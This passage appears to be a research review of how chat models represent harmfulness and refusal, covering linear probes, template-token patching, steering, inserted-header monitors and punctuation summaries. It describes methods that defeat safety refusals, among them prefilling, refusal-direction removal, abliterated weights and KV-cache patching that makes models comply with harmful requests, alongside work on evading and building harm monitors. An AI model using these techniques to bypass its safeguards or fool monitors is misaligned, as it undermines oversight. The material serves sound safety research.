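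Llorente-Saguer then fitted a direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts under each rule, using the same prompts, template and layer. The two directions were on average 73 degrees apart, where 0 degrees would mean they were identical and 90 would mean they were unrelated. Each direction still separated harmful from harmless prompts when applied to the other rule's vectors, with AUROCs from 0.91 to above 0.99.

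Two probes can both separate harmful from harmless prompts well even when their directions differ this much. Suppose harmful prompts score 3 standard deviations higher than harmless ones on each of two independent, normally distributed features. A probe that reads either feature alone has an AUROC of 0.98, even though the two probes' directions are at right angles.

Llorente-Saguer removed the final-token direction from the hidden states and trained new probes. AUROC fell by 0.19 to 0.40 at the final token but changed by at most 0.02 under max pooling, which shows that the max-pooled probes depended much less on that direction.

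Speaking of "the" harmfulness direction in a model is therefore misleading without saying how the researcher obtained it. If a jailbreak weakens one direction, a probe that uses another position or pooling rule may still detect the harmful request. The angle between the directions alone doesn't show that the model represents two separate concepts. The final-token direction may mostly reflect refusal, as the work on two positions suggests, or the pooling rules may give different views of one feature. Llorente-Saguer leaves this open. Max pooling also combines numbers from different tokens into a vector that usually doesn't occur anywhere in the model, so a direction fitted to it may not be one the model uses.

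Another of Llorente-Saguer's results supports the separation of harmfulness from refusal. Hobbyists publish "abliterated" models, whose weights they have edited to remove the refusal direction so that the models no longer refuse. In four model families, max-pooled probes detected harmful prompts in these models with AUROCs within 0.003 of those for the originals, so the edited models still hold information that separates harmful from harmless requests.

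### Detection at a 1% false-positive rate

The probes in this study have nearly the same AUROC, but their detection rates at a 1% false-positive rate differ far more. The first three rows of the table show results for probes with max pooling, averaged over 12 models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. The other rows show monitors that Llorente-Saguer ran on the same prompts, including ShieldGemma, a safety classifier from Google.

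| Monitor | AUROC | Detection rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Direction optimized for AUROC | 0.982 | 79.7% |
| Difference of means | 0.975 | 70.6% |
| Angle from a fitted direction | 0.962 | 60.7% |
| Latent Guard | 0.959 | 57.6% |
| ShieldGemma | 0.939 | 30.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.994 | 93.2% |

The gap arises because a few high-scoring harmless prompts determine the threshold but barely affect the AUROC. The test set had 750 harmless prompts, so the threshold lay around the seventh or eighth highest of their scores. Because the threshold depends on so few prompts, the detection rates are also imprecise. For the difference of means in Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, the estimated detection rate is 65%, with a 95% confidence interval from 55% to 74%.

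AUROC can remain high even when a probe detects far fewer harmful prompts. A direction fitted on Gemma-3 before chat training had an AUROC of 0.922 on the chat version but detected only 17.5% of harmful prompts, compared with 75.1% for a direction fitted on the chat version.

The choice of token also matters more by this measure. In the four chat models, Llorente-Saguer compared the last token of the bare instruction with the final prompt token of the same instruction in its chat template. Using the final prompt token raised AUROC from 0.972 to 0.993 and detection from 69% to 91%. Some of this gain may arise because the final prompt token also encodes the coming refusal, which usually coincides with harmfulness in standard test sets. If so, the gain would be smaller on harmful prompts that the model is about to answer.

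### Readable intent and later layers

A probe can detect harmful intent at the final prompt token even when the model then complies with the request. Li and Harris (2026), in *SafeDepth*, studied versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that save computation by skipping some layers for some tokens. They trained a probe at each of the 32 layers on the hidden state of the final prompt token. The layer-16 probe reached an AUROC of 0.946 on new prompts. Of 200 harmful prompts, 62 were classified as harmful by the layer-20 probe but still received a harmful answer.

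One experiment tested whether later layers affect the outcome by changing a single decision to run or skip a layer during the prompt pass. One prompt asked for a fake news report about a government disaster, and the layer-16 probe clearly marked it as harmful. The model refused when it ran layer 21 and wrote the report when it skipped that layer. Across all the tests, skipping one later layer turned a refusal into a harmful answer in six cases, and running a skipped layer turned a harmful answer into a refusal in one. In another 170 cases, the model refused either way. Changing a later layer can therefore reverse a refusal even after a probe can detect the harm, but a single layer rarely decides the outcome. The tests don't show at which token position the layer mattered.

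Li and Harris tested the position more directly. In a request for a tutorial on repairing authentication flaws, they replaced the final prompt token's hidden state at layer 16 with the one from a request for a tutorial on exploiting them. The model began by saying that it couldn't provide tutorials, but then explained how developers can repair the flaws. A random replacement of the same size didn't produce this opening. The replaced state shifted the model toward refusal but didn't change the topic, which later tokens could still get from the user's words. This single pair of prompts illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how common it is.

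In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) fitted a harm direction at each layer of models from four families and measured how closely the last token's hidden state matched it. In Llama-3.1-8B, the match stayed near zero for harmful prompts until about layer 8 and then rose steadily, while for harmless prompts it stayed flat or fluctuated. Given Mishra and colleagues' findings on later layers, part of the late rise may reflect the model's decision to refuse.

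### Separable datasets and random networks

A high AUROC may show only that the two sets of prompts look different. Llorente-Saguer took prompts from two widely used datasets and found that all the harmful ones (from AdvBench) ended in punctuation, but only 0.1% of the harmless ones (from Alpaca) did. A classifier that checked only for final punctuation had an AUROC above 0.99, so Llorente-Saguer removed the punctuation before fitting any directions. This problem is especially serious at the last instruction token, where the probe may be reading the punctuation mark itself.

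A more general check is to probe a network with random weights, which has learned nothing about harm. Researchers did this with Olmo 3 7B, an open model whose developers published versions from throughout its training. At 39 stages, from random initialization to the finished chat model, they computed difference-of-means directions for seven kinds of harmful prompts against harmless Alpaca instructions. AUROC was already very high at random initialization, where a probe that relied only on learned information about harm would score about 0.5. Even random weights turn different words into different vectors, so a probe can separate the prompts by vocabulary.

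Paraphrasing the test prompts lowered early AUROC scores to about 0.6 to 0.8 for some kinds of harm, but prompts about violence and privacy still scored near the maximum at initialization. The randomly initialized network came close to chance only in a stricter test, where the harmless prompts kept the sentence structure of the harmful ones and only the harmful content was replaced. In this test, AUROC rose with training, as it should if the model is learning something about harm. Paraphrasing the harmless prompts, which changed their structure, brought back high scores early in training.

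These results undermine any claim based only on a probe's high AUROC on standard harmful and harmless datasets. This applies to the near-perfect scores in Llorente-Saguer's study, although the probes there also separated harmful prompts from harmless ones that sound dangerous, with average AUROCs of at least 0.975. It also applies to Li and Harris's layer-16 probe, since they report no random-network control. Their experiments with skipped layers don't depend on the probe's AUROC. The 73-degree angle also doesn't depend on whether the probes detect harm or vocabulary.

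The link between the final prompt token and refusal has the strongest support. When one model refuses a prompt and another complies, both were given the same words, so vocabulary can't explain why each model's hidden states match its own response.

The evidence for harmfulness at the last instruction token is weaker. Harmful prompts that a model accepts may be closer to other harmful prompts there because they contain similar words. Mishra and colleagues found that a classifier based only on words reproduces part of the pattern, and they describe the signal as a judgment based mostly on wording. They found one clear sign that it goes beyond wording. On harmful requests with a persuasive argument, probes at the last instruction token had AUROCs about 0.11 higher than a classifier trained on sentence embeddings (vectors from a separate model that summarize a text's meaning). This held in all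 15 models, but the probes needed 2,000 labelled examples of each kind.

Steering provides separate evidence. In the Olmo experiments, directions from the earliest stages couldn't reliably control refusals in the finished chat model despite their high AUROCs, but directions from about 100,000 training steps onward could. Adding these later directions made the model refuse far more often, while subtracting them lowered its refusal rate only modestly from 31%, so harmfulness appears to be only one cause of refusal. The reply-inversion test likewise shows that the harmfulness direction affects the model's answer about harm, but not whether the direction represents harm itself or the vocabulary the model associates with it.

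## Interventions on chat-template tokens

A probe can detect a coming refusal at the final prompt token, but this doesn't show that the refusal depends on information stored at the template tokens. To test whether it does, researchers have replaced that information and inserted extra template tokens in the middle of an answer. Both lines of work build on an earlier finding that a chat model's safety depends largely on the first few words of its answer.

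### Shallow safety alignment

Safety alignment trains chat models to refuse harmful requests. Earlier work found that this training mostly changes the model's predictions for the first few tokens of an answer, and called this shallow safety alignment. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (Gu, Wang et al., 2025) gives three reasons for it. People put a refusal at the start of a reply, so the training examples do too. The training also penalizes large departures from the original model, which favours changing only a few predictions. Finally, every token depends on the ones before it, so changing the first few is enough to steer the rest. When Gu and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-chat 50 harmful requests, every refusal began with "I" and 96% began with "I cannot fulfill".

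Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found in *Any-Depth Alignment* that prefilling a response with only 25 harmful tokens cut refusal rates on a standard set of harmful requests from about 100% to below 10%. The template tokens come directly before these decisive first words, so they are a natural place to look for the model's decision to refuse.

### Template-anchored safety

In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) proposed that models learn a shortcut. When they start to answer, they rely too heavily on a summary collected at the template tokens instead of judging the user's words directly. Leong and colleagues called this template-anchored safety alignment and argued that it makes models vulnerable, because a jailbreak only has to disturb the summary. They tested six chat models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 2, Llama 3 and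 Mistral families. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one that had the same number of tokens.

One study first measured how much attention the final prompt token gives to the user's text and to the template tokens. For every head, it summed the attention weights over each region, then subtracted the average for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. On harmful requests, many heads attended less to the user's text and more to the template. One head in Llama-3-8B-Instruct attended to the word "tea" in a harmless request, but to the role name "assistant" in a harmful one. Averaged over all heads in that model, the share of attention on the user's text fell by 5 percentage points and the share on the template rose by 4.5.

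Llama-2-7B-chat behaved differently. Its attention to the user's text fell by 17.8 points, but attention to the template rose by only 2.5, while attention to the first token in the sequence rose by 15. Heads often attend to the first token when they have nothing useful to retrieve, so much of this shift may come from heads becoming inactive. Attention weights show which tokens a head attends to, but not what information it gets from them or whether the answer depends on that information.

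Leong and colleagues ran a harmful request and, in selected attention heads, replaced the values at either the user's text or the template tokens with those from the request's harmless partner. They left the final prompt token unpatched and applied a difference-of-means probe to it at the last layer to measure how far the model had moved towards complying. The probe distinguished harmful from harmless requests with an average accuracy of 98.7%.

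Replacing the values at the template tokens in a few influential heads moved the score strongly towards compliance. Replacing the values at the user's text had little effect, and in most of the models its effect remained much smaller than that of the template replacement even as more heads were patched.

The user's text still matters, since any sign of harm at the template tokens must have come from it. In the example prompt from the first section, suppose position 9 has already picked up such a sign from positions 2 to 8. Replacing the values at positions 2 to 8 afterwards leaves the copy at position 9 intact, and the final prompt token can still attend to it. The experiment therefore identifies the positions from which the final prompt token gets information directly. The results suggest that the template tokens pass information about harm from the user's text to the final prompt token.

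A second experiment supports the same conclusion. Leong and colleagues inserted single hidden states from a harmful prompt into its harmless counterpart and measured how much of the refusal score this restored. The states that restored the most were in the middle layers, at template tokens before the last one. Information about harm thus seems to pass from the user's words to the earlier template tokens and then to the final prompt token, where it determines whether the model refuses.

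A token outside the official template can apparently also help relay safety-relevant information. A case study on Gemma-2-2b used a single pair of prompts, one harmful and one harmless, that both ended in the same quotation mark. The hidden states at that mark had large effects in the middle layers, much like those at template tokens.

### Patching the template while the model answers

The score at the final prompt token only predicts how an answer will begin. To test whether the template also affects the rest of the answer, Leong and colleagues let the models write full replies to harmful requests. For each new answer token, they replaced the template's values in the KV cache with those from a harmless request in some attention heads, leaving the values at the user's words unchanged. The models then complied about as often as they did under three established jailbreak methods, and sometimes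 more often. The difference was largest for the two Llama 3 models, which resisted the other methods well. The comparison doesn't rank threats, since an experimenter with access to the model's internals has an advantage over someone who can only write prompts, but it does show that the apparent robustness of the Llama 3 models relied on a few positions.

In one case the patched model opened its answer with "A simple math problem!" and then fulfilled the original harmful request. The opening apparently came from the harmless request, whose topic was carried over with the patched values. The rest came from the user's own words, which the patch hadn't changed. Li and Harris's swap at the final prompt token similarly changed the opening but not the topic. The template tokens therefore strongly influence how the answer starts, while the details of the request remain available at other token positions.

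To study how jailbreaks affect the template tokens, Leong and colleagues also trained a probe at every layer and template token of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and counted how often it classified a state as harmful. For failed jailbreaks, this rate started low but rose sharply in the middle layers at the last few template tokens. For successful ones, it rose only slightly and was lower at every template position.

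That pattern fits the hypothesis, but it doesn't show that a successful attack erases all signs of harm. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* reports that attacks suppress particular attention heads, mostly in early layers, while other heads in the middle layers stay active even when the attack works. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues found that some successful jailbreaks still looked harmful at the last instruction token. A monitor that reads only template tokens may miss a jailbreak that remains detectable in other components or at other positions.

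### Detaching safety from the template

If relying on the template makes a model vulnerable, continuing to check for harm as it writes might make it safer. Leong and colleagues found that probes trained at template tokens also worked on answers. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, probes from the middle layers could distinguish harmful from harmless answers throughout their first 50 tokens.

They used such a probe to steer the model. At each answer token, with hidden state h and probe direction d,

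h′ = h + αd if h·d > λ, and h′ = h otherwise

where λ is the threshold and α the strength. If the answer starts to look harmful, the method adds more of the harmfulness signal, which makes the model more likely to refuse. The table shows how often three types of attack succeeded with and without this step.

| Model | Type of attack | Success without steering | Success with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
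| Gemma-2-9b | fixed role-play prompt | 89.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-2-9b | machine-generated suffix | 62.3% | 5.7% |
| Gemma-2-9b | repeated rewriting by another model | 94.3% | 11.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | fixed role-play prompt | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | machine-generated suffix | 29.6% | 3.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | repeated rewriting by another model | 56.6% | 16.2% |

The reductions are large, but Leong and colleagues chose the probe's layer and position partly by its accuracy on harmful answers that the last two types of attack had produced. The results are therefore weaker evidence about unfamiliar attacks. The comparison also covers only attacks, so it doesn't measure how many harmless answers the steering would interrupt. Leong and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept because it leaves the model's weights, and the shortcut in them, unchanged. They don't claim that every chat model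 has the weakness.

### Models that reason before answering

Reasoning models write a chain of thought between the template and the final answer, which adds many positions that can affect a refusal. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) tested one such model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, on 100 harmful requests that it normally refuses. They took a refusal direction from the template token that ends the user's turn and subtracted it at all positions.

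| Chain of thought | Steering | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| original, kept fixed | yes | 39% |
| removed | yes | 70% |
| written anew under steering | yes | 94% |
| the one written under steering, reused | no | 48% |

A direction from the marker that ends the chain of thought did little better with the original reasoning, at 43%. The original reasoning thus helped restore the refusal even while Yang and colleagues steered against it, and reasoning written under steering undid about half of the refusals by itself. Because they steered at every position, the experiment doesn't show how much the template tokens contribute. But in this model, changing a direction that is readable at the template is no longer enough to control refusal reliably, since the written reasoning also influences whether the model refuses.

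The signal can also weaken as soon as reasoning begins. *First Token Matters* (2026) tracked the refusal direction across tokens in several reasoning models and found that the signal dropped around the first generated token on harmful requests. One model had a similar drop on harmless requests, so the drop alone is not a reliable warning sign.

### Inserting a header into the middle of an answer

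The experiments described so far concern the template tokens in their usual place. Zhang and colleagues studied what happens when the assistant header appears again after the model has written part of a harmful answer.

Suppose the model has written 100 tokens in reply to the example prompt, at positions 12 to 111. A monitor makes a branch from the KV cache and appends the template tokens again, at positions 112 to 114. It reads the hidden state at the assistant header, position 113, then discards the branch. The reply continues from position 111, unaffected by the branch.

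Zhang and colleagues compared probes at the inserted header with probes at the last generated token, using harmless conversations from public datasets and harmful answers from a GPT model they had fine-tuned to misbehave. They cut each answer to 500 tokens and took a hidden state every 25 tokens, which gave 600,000 training examples and 60,000 for validation. About two thirds were harmless, so always predicting "harmless" would be 67% accurate. Linear probes at the inserted header exceeded 99.5% accuracy in models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Qwen, DeepSeek and gpt-oss families. Probes at the last generated token did considerably worse in every family.

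In two-dimensional maps of the hidden states in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, harmful and harmless cases overlapped directly after the prompt. As the answer grew, they separated more clearly at the inserted header but became more mixed at the last generated token. The accuracy figures are stronger evidence than these maps, which discard most of a vector's dimensions, so overlap in a map doesn't prove that a probe on the full vector would fail.

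Zhang and colleagues also varied the inserted tokens in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Where the probe reads | Result |
|---|---|
| role token ("assistant") | often the best, sometimes better than the last token of the full header |
| end marker or another control token, inserted alone | far better than a line break |
| "assistant", inserted alone | far better than a line break |
| ordinary line break | much weaker than the header tokens |
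| last generated token, nothing inserted | much weaker than the header tokens |

The token in the extra position therefore matters, because a line break also adds a position and that is not enough. The token doesn't have to be the role name, since Ministral-8B's template has no role token at this point and the probe there reads the marker that closes the user's message.

The probe that scored 99.5% could be detecting writing style, because a single fine-tuned model wrote all the harmful answers and the harmless ones came from elsewhere. This is mainly a problem for the claim that the header encodes harmfulness specifically. It affects the comparison between positions less, because both probes used the same texts and only one was nearly perfect.

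### Refusal rates and false positives

Zhang and colleagues built two defences that use the inserted header. The first, which they call rethinking, needs no training. The model continues from the header for up to 20 tokens, and the system stops the answer if this continuation contains a refusal. The second applies the linear probe to the header and stops the answer if the probe flags it.

In the main test, Gemma-2-9b received a harmful request and the first 500 tokens of a harmful answer. In the table, "deep alignment" means extra training on examples that switch to a refusal partway through a harmful answer. "Self-defence" means asking the model whether its previous response was harmful, and Llama Guard 4 is a separate safety classifier with 12 billion parameters. The refusal column gives the range over four sets of harmful requests, and the next column gives the range over seven ordinary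 benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, coding and general knowledge. The last column covers XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that contain alarming words.

| Method | Refused or stopped after 500 harmful tokens | False positives, ordinary benchmarks | False positives, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0–1.3% | 0.0–1.5% | 14.0% |
| Deep alignment | 47.0–61.3% | 0.0–2.0% | 12.8% |
| Self-defence | 95.0–99.2% | 0.1–3.4% | 20.6% |
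| Llama Guard 4 | 91.0–94.9% | 0.1–13.2% | 1.3% |
| Header, rethinking | 79.2–93.6% | 0.0–0.6% | 6.2% |
| Header, probe | 99.7–100% | 0.0–1.8% | 0.4% |

The false-positive rates for the two header methods count only the flags those methods raise. The 14.0% in the first row are refusals by Gemma itself. Adding a probe doesn't remove these refusals, and it causes a few extra stops.

The harmful openings in this test came from the same fine-tuned GPT model as the probe's training examples, so the near-perfect detection rate may partly reflect that model's writing style. Two other tests are less affected by this problem. When jailbreak prompts led Gemma-2-9b to write its own harmful answers, the probe reduced the average success rate of four attacks from over 50% to 2%. The rethinking method, which uses no probe, raised refusals from almost none to between 79% and 94%. It also worked on Claude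 Sonnet 4, a 2025 Anthropic model whose hidden states are not public. Long harmful openings lowered that model's refusal rate to between 0% and 15%, and inserting a second assistant turn brought it back to at least 90%.

Because the probe reuses the cache, each check takes about 25 milliseconds and 2 to 3 megabytes, regardless of the answer's length. A separate guard model similar in size to the 8-billion-parameter chat model needs nearly 500 milliseconds and 938 megabytes for a 10,000-token answer.

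### Gathered information or a refusal habit

Zhang and colleagues describe the model's safety judgment as concentrated in the header tokens, but when a header is inserted partway through a harmful answer, the information the probe reads there was already recoverable from the cache, spread over the user's request and the answer so far. The causal mask prevents the insertion from changing earlier positions, and any sign of harm at the inserted tokens must come from those positions, as it does for the template tokens in a prompt. At the header, the model gathers this information into one vector that a linear probe can read.

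Gathering signals from many tokens at one position can make harm much easier to detect. As an idealized example, suppose each of 25 answer tokens carries an independent signal of harm, so that harmful and harmless cases differ by half a standard deviation at any one token. A probe on a single token then has an AUROC of 0.64. A probe on a position that averages all 25 has an AUROC of 0.96, because the cases differ there by 2.5 standard deviations.

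The last generated token can attend to the same earlier positions, so it probably does worse because of what it has to predict. In the middle of a sentence, the next word depends mostly on grammar and topic, whereas the first word after an assistant header depends on whether the model refuses. Training therefore favors collecting evidence of harm at the header much more than at an arbitrary word. Some of that evidence may already have been computed at earlier tokens. The model may also compute it at the header, using the meaning of the earlier words, and the probe results don't distinguish between the two.

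The inserted header may prompt a refusal simply because refusals came directly after an assistant header in training, without the model reassessing the text. Some of Zhang and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They tracked several internal features linked to refusal in Gemma 2 during one harmful answer. The features were almost inactive throughout the answer, then became strongly active at the inserted header, especially at the role token and the line break after it. The rethinking method also works best in models with strong refusal training.

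But the habit must depend on something in the preceding text. An assistant header also comes before every helpful answer, and when Zhang and colleagues inserted one into harmless answers on the ordinary benchmarks, a refusal followed in at most 0.6% of cases. So even on the sceptical reading, the model collects information about harm from earlier positions. Researchers still dispute whether the vector at the header represents the harmfulness of the text or the model's tendency to refuse it.

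Two results suggest that the probe detects more than refusal. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B often failed to refuse after an inserted header, yet the probe still flagged nearly all the harmful answers. Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemma-2-9b on harmful answers, which weakens its tendency to refuse, and the probe still caught about 90% of harmful openings. These results don't rule out that the probe detects only refusal, because both models could retain a weak inclination to refuse that doesn't show in their output. It is also plausible that a header holds information about both harmfulness and refusal, since Zhao and colleagues separated the two at two prompt positions.

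The dispute affects how far a monitor can rely on this method. If the header collects any information relevant to the next reply, inserting one might also expose deception or a hidden plan. If the header mainly triggers what the model learned in refusal training, the method will work for the kinds of harm that this training covered and may reveal little else. Zhang and colleagues tested only harmful content in chat models, so their results can't settle which explanation is right.

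## Measurements of names, punctuation and line breaks as summaries

Ordinary text has positions where a model could gather information from earlier tokens, just as a chat template does. The last token of a name, a comma or a full stop is the first position that can attend to the whole name, phrase or sentence. If models summarize the text there, a monitor could check only a few positions in a long document. Researchers have looked for such summaries mostly in names, film reviews and logic puzzles rather than in harmful requests.

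### The last token of a name or word

The pieces of a split word often mean nothing by themselves. Llama-2-7b's tokenizer, for example, divides "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". Early studies of factual recall found that models assemble stored information about a name at its last token. For "The Space Needle", that token is "le". "Space" alone doesn't identify the name, since it could also begin "Space Jam" or "Space Station".

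In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) examined whether the last token of a name also keeps a record of the name's individual tokens. They trained linear probes on hidden states of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b to identify the current token, the next one or one of the previous three. At the last token of a name, the probes' accuracy for the current and previous tokens fell sharply in the early layers. At "Wars" in "Star Wars", for instance, a probe would fail to recover "Star" or even "Wars" after those layers. The last tokens of multi-token words in Wikipedia showed the same drop, but other tokens did not.

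Feucht and colleagues called this effect erasure and took it as a sign that the model replaces the pieces with a representation of the whole. They searched Wikipedia articles for token sequences with strong erasure. Multi-token words or names made up 44.9% of the sequences they found in Llama-2-7b, but 5% in Llama-3-8b. The search also missed nearly all the multi-token words in the text. The word "erasure" overstates the probe results. Different prompts still produce different hidden states, so the information about the pieces may remain in a form that these probes can't read.

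Later work tested the process with interventions. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) artificially split single-token words into pieces. They compared the hidden state at the last piece, near the end of the network, with the one the model computes for the unsplit word. In Llama-2-7B, the two states were close for "po" + "or" but not for "err" + "or". The last piece is the same in both, so the difference must come from the first piece through attention. Across thousands of such pairs, copying the attention output at the second layer from the successful word to the failed one moved the result 53% of the way towards the successful word.

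When two words share their first piece, as in "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od", copying the attention output had almost no effect, but copying the output of the multilayer perceptron in the same layer closed 53% of the gap. Attention thus brings a signal from the first piece, and the perceptron combines it with the last piece. In longer words, the middle pieces help relay the signal. Busigin and Pinter found the same two steps in twelve models from eight families, always within roughly the first third of the layers.

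The process can fail. Splitting "advanced" into "advance" + "d" led the model to continue with "raft", as if "d" had begun a new word. The method also can't test the rare names and technical terms that a monitor for dangerous chemistry would depend on, because these have no single-token version for comparison.

A probe may read a fact at one token when the model's answer depends on a copy at another. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) studied texts in which objects are put into and taken out of numbered boxes. In Llama-70B, a probe could tell from the box number that an object had been removed, but changing the information at that token did not change the answer. The answer appeared to depend on the copy at the object's name. When an object was added to a box, the answer depended on the copy at the box number.

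### Sentiment at commas and full stops

The idea that punctuation can summarize a phrase comes largely from *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* by Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023). They found a direction in hidden states that separates positive from negative sentiment, then looked for the token positions where models use it.

One test used short stories about two people. A story might begin "John hates parties, and avoids them whenever possible", describe Mark as loving parties, and end "One day, they were invited to a grand gala. John feels very". The model should prefer "nervous" to "excited". In Pythia-2.8b, some important attention heads attended mainly to the comma after "John hates parties" and less to the words before it.

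Tigges and colleagues tested what these heads get from the comma by replacing attention values with those from a story with the opposite preferences. They kept the attention weights fixed to stop the model from attending elsewhere. Replacing the values for the whole phrases, including the commas, reduced the model's preference for the right word by 75%. Replacing only those for the words reduced it by 38%, and replacing only those for the commas reduced it by about as much, 37%.

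In another test, they put irrelevant text, such as a description of John's hat, after each statement of preference. The table shows the effect of replacing the values at the full stops and, for comparison, at the words before them.

| Irrelevant tokens added | Effect of full stops relative to words |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 18 | 0.92 |
| 22 | 1.15 |

The model relied more on the full stops as the distance grew. If this trend continues, punctuation could matter more in long prompts, but the longest distance tested was only 22 tokens, about one sentence.

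Tigges and colleagues also tested Pythia-2.8b on real film reviews that contained at least one comma and that the model classified correctly. Removing the sentiment direction at every token lowered accuracy from 100% to 62%. Removing it only at commas lowered accuracy to 82%, which is nearly half the drop. Removing random directions had almost no effect. Sentiment is a single scale from negative to positive, so a comma can hold it without holding the content of the phrase. Tigges and colleagues hoped that such methods would eventually help detect deception, but they did not test this.

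### Rebuilding text from one position

Other researchers have measured how much of the preceding text they can recover from one token. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, merged a token's hidden states from all layers into one vector e. They then trained a copy of the language model to write out the text before that token from e alone. The score for token i is

C = −log P(w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁ | e)

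where w₁ to wᵢ₋₁ are the preceding tokens. A lower score means that the copy can reconstruct the text more accurately.

On Wikipedia text, determiners (such as "the"), prepositions and punctuation had the lowest scores, while nouns and adjectives had the highest. Determiners and punctuation ranked lowest in all the OPT, Phi and Llama models tested. Razzhigaev and colleagues suggest that models may use these apparently minor tokens to collect context.

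The high-ranking tokens aren't all at the ends of phrases, since "the" usually starts one. Perhaps a noun's hidden state has less room for earlier text because it also represents the noun, but the scores don't measure this. The scores also depend on how well the copy learns to reconstruct text, and a language model can guess some of the missing words.

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, used a stricter measure. They took the hidden state at the full stop after a sentence or list, at five depths in each of seven models, including Llama-3.1-8b, Qwen3-14b and Gemma-3-27b, and trained a separate transformer to reproduce the preceding words exactly from it.

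| Text before the full stop | Example | Exact reconstructions |
|---|---|---|
| simple sentence | The spy helped the poet | 100% |
| list of three to five nouns | lion, trouble, kindness | typically above 85% |
| complex sentence | The polite runner avoided the magician after the sailor hired the photographer | typically above 50% |

The simple sentences were perfectly recoverable after every layer, including the first, but they contained little information. With 80 nouns and 16 verbs, there are 80 × 16 × 80 = 102,400 possible sentences, so identifying one takes about 17 bits. Identifying a list of five nouns from a vocabulary of 300 takes about 41 bits. These results show that a full stop can hold a short sentence from a familiar template, but not that it holds a paragraph of ordinary prose.

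McCoy and colleagues also found that a simple formula closely approximates these hidden states:

h ≈ W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

Here fᵢ is a vector for a word and rᵢ is a vector for its place in the sentence. The symbol ⊗ multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other, which ties the word to its place. W and b convert the sum into a vector of the right size. Because each word has its own term, a researcher can subtract the term for "spy as subject" and add the one for "astronaut as subject".

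Such edits usually made the separate transformer write the altered sentence or list. This shows how the vector at the full stop represents the words, but not that the original language model uses what is stored there, because that model never processed the edited vectors.

### Deleting words and punctuation

Razzhigaev and colleagues tested whether minor tokens matter by deleting them from two benchmarks. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and BABILong requires the model to find facts in up to 4,000 tokens of mostly irrelevant text. Stopwords are common function words such as "the" and "and". In the last row, GPT-4o removed only the stopwords and punctuation that it classified as unnecessary to the meaning. The results are for Llama-3-8B.

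| Removed from the text | Accuracy on MMLU | Accuracy on BABILong |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.430 | 0.388 |
| punctuation | 0.419 | 0.359 |
| articles | 0.415 | 0.389 |
| stopwords | 0.365 | 0.331 |
| stopwords and punctuation | 0.351 | 0.307 |
| tokens chosen by GPT-4o | 0.403 | 0.360 |

Most of the drop in MMLU accuracy came from removing stopwords, while removing punctuation alone lowered accuracy by only 0.011. Stopwords carry meaning. For example, "a letter from Anna to Ben" becomes "letter Anna Ben", which no longer shows who wrote to whom. GPT-4o's more careful selection reduces this problem, but accuracy still fell.

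Even careful deletion produces text of a kind that is rare in training data. It also moves later words to new positions and changes their hidden states. Accuracy could fall for any of these reasons, even if the deleted tokens held no summary.

*Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar effect but attributes it to models relying on superficial patterns in the wording. Removing a single, apparently unimportant token from some of its questions made accuracy collapse completely. The deletion tests therefore show that models are sensitive to minor tokens, but not that they store context in them.

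### Zeroing and swapping hidden states

In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025; Findings of EACL 2026), Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues tested small versions of GPT-2, DeepSeek and Gemma by changing their hidden states, which leaves the text intact. They first fine-tuned the models to answer logic questions with "True", "False" or "Unknown". A typical prompt was "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?"

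They set the hidden states at the full stops and question mark to zero, one layer at a time. If accuracy collapsed, they called the punctuation necessary at that layer. They also zeroed everything except the punctuation, and called the punctuation sufficient if accuracy stayed high. Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in 5 of GPT-2's 12 layers, 1 of DeepSeek's 24 and none of Gemma's.

The GPT-2 result depends heavily on the question mark, which was necessary and sufficient on its own in the last five layers. The question mark is also the last token in the example prompt. If GPT-2 produced its answer at that position, any other final token would probably have shown the same effect, so the result is weak evidence that punctuation has a special role.

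The result for full stops alone is harder to interpret. Keeping only their hidden states at layer 7 was enough for high accuracy, but in the example prompt they come before the question, so the causal mask prevents them from holding any information about it. If the test prompts had the same order, the model must have predicted the answer from the facts and rules alone, perhaps accurately because some answers are more common after certain facts.

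Layer 4 of GPT-2 gave another puzzling result. Accuracy was high when only the question mark kept its hidden state, but low when all tokens except the full stops kept theirs, even though these included the question mark. Chauhan and colleagues suggested that the other tokens "dilute" the question mark. To test this, they kept the question mark, zeroed the full stops and restored a growing share of the other tokens, and accuracy gradually fell.

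A possible explanation is that attention mixes the values from many positions. Suppose a head gives the question mark a weight of 20 and every other token a weight of 1, before scaling the weights to sum to one. With four other active tokens, the question mark supplies 20/24, or 83%, of the mixture. With 60, it supplies 25%. A zeroed token adds little or nothing, so zeroing most tokens can make the remaining signal unusually clear.

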